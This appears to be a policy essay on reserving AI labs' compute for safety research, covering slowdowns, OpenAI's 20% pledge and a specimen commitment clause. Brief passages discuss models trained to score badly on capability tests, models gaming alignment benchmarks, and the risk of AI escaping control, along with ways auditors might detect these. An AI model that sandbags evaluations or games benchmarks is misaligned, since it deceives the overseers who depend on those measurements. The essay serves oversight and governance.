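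*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the relevant problems. He thinks today's models show them clearly, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

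In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). If alignment research is limited by people rather than compute, moving these employees may help it more than giving it their teams' chips would.

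The AI Futures Project would limit compute directly by requiring companies to use at least 70% of it for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research would. The publication requirement should discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research, because each company would pay the full cost of its work and share the benefits with every competitor. A simpler version, which the group sees as a stopgap, would pause capability research by reserving all compute for customers.

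Dean and Larsen illustrate a milder shift with a hypothetical lab. The lab cuts capability work, including customer traffic that feeds into training, from 66% of its compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to misuse classifiers and only 7 to safety and other non-capability research, so the shift helps safety mostly by giving it more time.

Dean and Larsen also roughly estimate that a stricter rule, capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors, by about a year. Gan's formula gives a similar delay of about nine months for a cut from 66% to 15%, although it covers a different period. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

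A government could also slow research without moving any chips by imposing a deployment lag, which would let companies use only older models for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on research compute as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. The post's ideal policy combines the two, because caps slow research immediately while lags have more long-term benefits.

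These sources disagree about when to slow down. With a large budget, Gan's best schedules cut capability research most at the start. This delays every later model and lengthens exposure only while models are fairly safe. The AI Futures Project objects to a constant cap because most of the delay it creates comes while capability is low. It prefers to slow down late, when the risk is higher and more capable AIs can help with alignment. Gan's baseline leaves out that help, since it assumes a month of safety research is equally valuable early or late. If AI makes alignment research much more productive, a late slowdown looks better, provided the lab still has enough control to carry it out.

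### Rivals

A lab can take compute from its customers without losing its place in the race to build more capable models, but it may lose that place if it slows its research. This is why most of these plans involve rules for every company, though such rules may protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

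Rules for American companies don't bind Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room for a partial slowdown because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

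By that estimate, the American lab could cut its research compute to 29% of its original level and still match the Chinese lab's speed. If both labs started with 66% of their compute in capability research, the American lab could cut that share to 19%, close to Dean and Larsen's 20%. Capping the share at 15% would make the American lab about a tenth slower than the Chinese lab.

This margin would shrink if China pooled its chips or export controls failed. It would also be of little use if China could steal the American models. Parrack counts the risk of theft as a reason to slow down, since labs need time to improve their security.

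### Revenue

Customers pay for the chips that safety researchers use, so taking too much compute from customers could leave less for safety later. Anthropic can't lightly turn away paying customers, because it has large bills to meet. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts its infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion. Contractual conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of that, and some payments run until 2045.

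Gan's model assumes a fixed fleet size, so it leaves out this effect. As a rough check, suppose customers lose 11.5% of their services, revenue falls by the same percentage, and the lab can then afford 11.5% fewer chips. If safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, safety research still gets 2.6 times as many chips as it would have had with 5% of the original fleet. The objection is stronger if customers leave permanently for a competitor.

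Taking the compute from capability research may raise revenue at first, because the lab can sell some of the freed capacity. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. The lab loses revenue later if competitors that didn't slow down have better models to sell.

### Chips that safety research can't use

The earlier estimates suggest that alignment researchers would struggle to use a sudden large increase in compute. This is a good reason not to give them all the chips a slowdown frees, but a weak reason to oppose the slowdown itself. In Gan's model, halving the research share adds 23% to the safety knowledge a lab has at completion, even if every freed chip goes to customers. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% without slowing down adds 36%. Researchers who need time to interpret results, or who must finish one step before starting the next, may benefit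 more from the slowdown.

Customers may not be able to use all the freed chips either, especially if the lab built them into clusters for training. The lab could then run more monitoring or, as the AI Futures Project suggests, give compute to outside safety organisations. Otherwise, some chips would sit idle, which wastes money but also means that slowing research takes little from customers.

### One international project

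Suppose governments ran frontier AI development as a single project, with few customers and no rival close behind. The project could take little compute from its customers, and each further percentage point it took would hurt them more than the last. In Gan's baseline, once customers hold less than about 22% of compute, taking it from capability research is a smaller loss than taking it from customers, even if customers could later use every chip that the research frees. The project would therefore mostly be choosing between safety and capability research.

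The table applies Gan's formulas to a hypothetical project that initially uses 90% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 5% for serving users. It assumes the project would take 18 months at those shares.

| Capability research | Safety research | Months to completion | Safety knowledge at completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 45% | 21.5 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 75% | 27.4 | 3.7 |
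| 20% | 20% | 27.4 | 2.3 |

Moving the first 40 percentage points of compute to safety research more than doubles the safety knowledge and delays the project by three and a half months. In the last row, safety researchers can use only 20% of the compute, and another 55% serves users or sits idle. The project learns almost as much as in the second row because it takes six months longer. The project has no lead to protect, but for a company with a rival a year behind, a delay of more than nine months would use up most of its lead.

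The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year for American rules alone. If the agreement also froze the fleet at its starting size, the schedule with 20% of compute in capability research would take about 67 months instead of 27. Even with the original shares, the schedule would take about 32 months instead of 18.

Delay would still have downsides. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slower AI progress could mean more deaths like that. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that international restraint would tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development. Carlsmith also expects algorithms to be harder to control than chips. As algorithms improve, any compute outside an international agreement becomes more dangerous, so a project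 with no close rival today might have one in a few years.

Unused chips are dangerous if the agreement collapses. In the last row of the table, the project could switch the spare 55% to capability research and almost double its speed immediately. A project that expects to have that many spare chips should probably buy fewer.

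## Writing a commitment: fixed percentage or tied to capability

A lab can promise safety research a fixed amount of compute, a fixed percentage of whatever compute the lab has, or a percentage that rises when its models pass stated capability levels (a capability-indexed commitment). OpenAI's 2023 promise, the best known so far, shows how much depends on the wording.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the post, it said the compute would be used over four years for superintelligence alignment in general, to which it expected many teams to contribute. It also said the new team's work would add to its existing safety work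 on models like ChatGPT.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount in OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company revised every quarter. Managers also routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, extra chips between budgets. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike wrote publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

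In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the promise differently. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period", that this was always meant for safety efforts across the company, and that it was still keeping the promise. The announcement partly supports this, since it mentioned many teams. But "AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment, and the announcement had treated safety work on existing models as separate. If that work counts, OpenAI could have met part of the pledge with work it was already doing.

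### Four readings of one promise

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. People outside the company were also unsure which chips counted. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and some people took it to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would have in that time.

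The table shows the share of OpenAI's compute that each reading would require if the fleet doubled every year. The last column gives the total, where 1.0 is all the compute the 2023 fleet could provide in a year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8 |
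| 20% of one year's output of the 2023 fleet, spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.2 |

The first reading requires 15 times as much compute as the last two. If the fleet grew 2.6-fold a year instead of doubling, the evenly spread version would fall to 0.3% in the fourth year.

The last reading is the most troubling, because under it OpenAI couldn't break the promise before July 2027, when the four years end. If only the team's own work counted, giving the team 1% to 2% in the first year would have broken the promise on the other three readings but not on this one. The pledge also covered only chips OpenAI had in 2023, so it could have been met entirely with aging hardware.

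Kahn's sources also said that when Sutskever left, the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute, though one of them said the shortage had existed since the team's first days. Under a well-written commitment, the team would not need an influential member to get its compute.

### A third of research budgets

In 2024, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for a much larger share, which Gan summarises as at least a third of developers' AI R&D budgets for safety and ethical use. Salaries count toward a commitment like this. If OpenAI's whole research budget in 2024 was the reported $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a third would be about $570 million, and the company could spend all of it on staff. If it instead spent half of its salary budget on safety, it would need to add about $220 million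 of compute, or 22% of its research compute.

This flexibility helps when a shortage of people is the constraint, because a lab can hire reviewers with money but not with GPU-hours. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to guarantee researchers a certain amount of compute. "Ethical use" could also include work on privacy or bias, so a lab might meet the target with very little alignment research.

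### Tying the share to capability

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a capability-indexed commitment. Labs would give safety 25% of their compute by the time AI reaches 205 points on the ECI, and more after that. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported.

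The 25% comes from nuclear power. As a lower bound, safety often makes up 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs, and ptd takes the midpoint. The 205 seems to come from comparing the damage done by AI attacks and nuclear accidents. The worst nuclear accident, Chernobyl, cost about $700 billion. The most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, cost $3 billion to $6 billion, when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because a 5-point gain used to go with a doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete. Chernobyl's damage is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings above the hack's, which gives a score between 203 and 208.

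Neither number has much support. The nuclear figure covers building known protections into a plant, which resembles a lab's monitoring and misuse classifiers more than its research. The trigger depends heavily on the doubling assumption, which ptd admits is inaccurate. The same method would give a trigger of 238 to 248 if danger doubled every 10 points, and 186 to 189 if it doubled every 2.5. The cost of a theft is also a poor guide to when people might lose control of an AI.

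The trigger may come too late even if the assumption is right. Danger would be more than 70 times today's level before any lab had to reach 25%. An AI that outperforms top experts, which ptd places at 210, would be only 5 points away. ptd accepts that 25% by then is not enough, but defends the proposal as feasible and says it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

The AI Futures Project would base the first increase in the minimum on experience with the rule. It would start at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of that compute on capability research. Suppose Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab, which uses 64% of its compute for capability research, met the minimum by moving chips from other uses into capability research and labeling that work as safety. If the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a 5% minimum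 would speed up the lab's capability research by about 4%, and a 25% minimum by about 18%.

The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a pilot of 5% to 20%. Companies would publish the results of this safety research and most of the code, and researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%. After that, they would adjust the shares further based on measured capability. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies may keep their production code out of these experiments to avoid leaking it through publication, which would make the research less relevant to their real models.

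The think tank IFP proposes a different trigger, based on thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to create severe risks. A company that passed one would have an incentive to move resources either to safety and resilience research or to spreading existing AI more widely. It could therefore respond by serving more customers, without giving safety researchers anything extra.

A trigger could also depend on risk itself, which matters most. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. It is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark means that a model is safe or that training taught it to game the benchmark. For now, a capability score is much easier to agree on.

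### How the forms compare

| | Fixed amount | Fixed percentage | Tied to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Good, if stated in H100-equivalent hours | Good, once the base and period are clear | Worse, because it also needs a test |
| Easiest way to cheat | Supply old chips | Relabel other work as safety research | Relabel work, test models late or make them score badly |
| Fit to need | Shrinks relative to the lab | Grows with the lab, whatever the danger | Follows the danger, if the test measures it |
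| Wasted compute | Little after the first year | Most at the start | Most just after each increase |
| Likely dispute | Which chips count | What counts as safety research | The same, and whether a model has passed the threshold |

A company could train a model to score badly on tests of its AI research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this, for example by fine-tuning the model on such tasks to see if its score jumps, or by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of the training. The project would also include private benchmarks, which are harder to game.

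Disputes and waste are both worse when the required share jumps at a single threshold. Suppose a lab must go from 5% to 25% when its model reaches 205. If the score could be off by 2 points, a lab with 100,000 H100s might have to move 20,000 of them because of an error in measurement. It would have every reason to contest the result. A sliding scale lowers the stakes:

required share = 5% + 20% × (score − 175) ÷ 30

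On this scale, from 175 to 205 points, an error of 2 points moves only about 1,300 chips.

A gradual rise also gives researchers time to prepare. Suppose they can increase the share of compute they use by half each quarter. If the reserved share jumped suddenly to 25%, they would leave 39% of the reserved compute unused in the first year. If it instead climbed to 25% in equal steps over six quarters, they would leave about 1% of the reserved compute unused.

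Whether the need for compute rises with capability depends on the type of work, as discussed under timing. A commitment tied to capability can also shrink. In Gan's front-loaded schedule, the safety share drops once models reach a set level of ability.

A government could avoid defining safety research by capping capability research, as Dean and Larsen propose. If the line between capped and exempt work proved hard to draw, Westover and Sheffield suggest extending the cap to some safety or product work. A minimum safety share has no such fallback, because somebody has to decide what counts as safety. But a cap guarantees safety researchers very little compute, since most of what it frees can go to customers, as it does in Dean and Larsen's example.

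### What a constant share costs

A regulator might hesitate to fix a percentage before knowing how productive safety research is. Gan tested how much this uncertainty matters, using 13 versions of the 18-month model described earlier. The versions differ in, among other things, how productive safety research is, how well its findings carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator has to choose one constant split of compute without knowing which version is true.

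In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chosen split raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best constant split for someone who knew the truth. At the limit on lost services used in the earlier sections, it raised the chance by at most 0.15 points. When Gan also varied other assumptions, the largest difference was 1.13 points.

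In the other three versions, safety work also advances capability, and the regulator's ignorance makes a far larger difference. With the same limit on lost services, and customers able to use all the chips freed later, the worst difference was 5.9 points. It was between 7.2 and 10.7 points when Gan varied the other assumptions. If safety work speeds up new models, a given safety share delays them less and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could require more safety research for the same loss of services. Knowing in advance whether safety work has this effect would eliminate the 5.9-point difference, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

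These results compare constant splits only with one another, so they don't show that a constant share is the best kind of commitment, and Gan's front-loaded schedule did better. They also don't show that a constant share makes anyone safe. If danger continues after the 18 months and customers can use all the freed chips, the chosen split leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Still, the results suggest that a regulator can set a share without first settling how productive safety research is, as long as someone measures how much that research advances capability.

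### A specimen clause

In the White House Accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. As Gan notes, the accord doesn't require any compute for safety research. A clause like the one below could add that requirement. Each term is in italics, followed by the reason for it. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

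**Base.** *The safety share is a percentage of all compute that the company owns, rents or uses through partners, in H100-equivalent hours, including idle chips. Safety researchers get the newest chips in the same proportion as the rest of the company.* If the percentage applied only to research compute, the company could reduce the amount it must provide by labelling research as product work. The requirement about new chips prevents the company from meeting its commitment with its oldest hardware.

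**Period.** *The company must meet the share every quarter, starting two quarters after it begins keeping records.* A quarterly requirement evens out most week-to-week swings and prevents the company from putting off all the work until the final year. The delay gives it time to set up its compute accounting. Anthropic doesn't plan its compute by individual workload, and according to Gan it relied on best-effort labels for its 6% estimate.

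**Categories.** *Only research counts, and at least half of it must be alignment research. The company reports monitoring and misuse classifiers separately. Research that may also improve capabilities counts only if the company publishes the results.* The first two sentences stop the company from replacing alignment research with safeguards or other safety work, which the broad wording of OpenAI's letter would allow. The last sentence lets useful alignment research count even if it has commercial benefits, but makes the company share those benefits with its competitors.

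**Trigger.** *The share is 5% until the company's best model, released or not, scores 175 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then rises by two thirds of a percentage point for each further point, up to 25% at 205. An independent evaluator tests every model, partly on private tasks, before the company uses it for research. If the company disputes the score, the evaluator's figure applies until they agree. New benchmarks enter the index only with a published conversion from old scores.* Anthropic's safety research probably already uses 3% to 6% of the company's compute, so the initial 5% should be manageable. The test has to include unreleased models because a lab can use them to speed up its research. The evaluator's figure applies during a dispute so that the company gains nothing by prolonging it. The conversion rule keeps the trigger from moving when the benchmarks change.

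**Carry-over.** *If safety researchers choose not to use part of their share, the company adds the unused part to the next quarter's share, in percentage points. Anything still unused after two quarters goes to outside safety researchers.* Teams can then wait for good experiments instead of running poor ones at the end of a quarter to use up their share. Percentage points are better than GPU-hours because the fleet grows. If the fleet grew 2.6-fold a year, a fixed number of GPU-hours would be only 62% as large a share of it six months later, so the company would gain by delaying. The remainder goes to outside researchers because they are probably shorter of chips than the company's own teams.

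**Audit.** *An outside auditor checks the company's totals against its chip logs and supplier contracts, examines a random sample of projects, and estimates how much the safety research advanced capabilities. The auditor also publishes how much compute safety researchers asked for and how much of it the company refused. An executive signs a statement that the company did no capability research on compute missing from the logs.* The public learned of OpenAI's refused requests only after the team was gone. Dean and Larsen recommend an explicit statement about compute outside the logs because a company can drift into misreporting without anyone intending to deceive. At Anthropic, the auditors could be the outside evaluators it plans to embed, whose job will include monitoring figures such as compute allocation.

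**Remedy.** *If the company denies safety researchers compute that falls within their share, it must give them one and a half times the shortfall in the next quarter, taken from capability research. If it falls short two quarters in a row, it may not start a new pretraining run until it has provided all the compute due.* OpenAI's pledge set no penalty for falling short. A fine could be too small to matter at a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, where one percentage point costs about $100 million. Under this clause, a company that provided 4% instead of 5% would have to provide 6.5% in the next quarter, so taking chips from safety research would soon slow its capability research.
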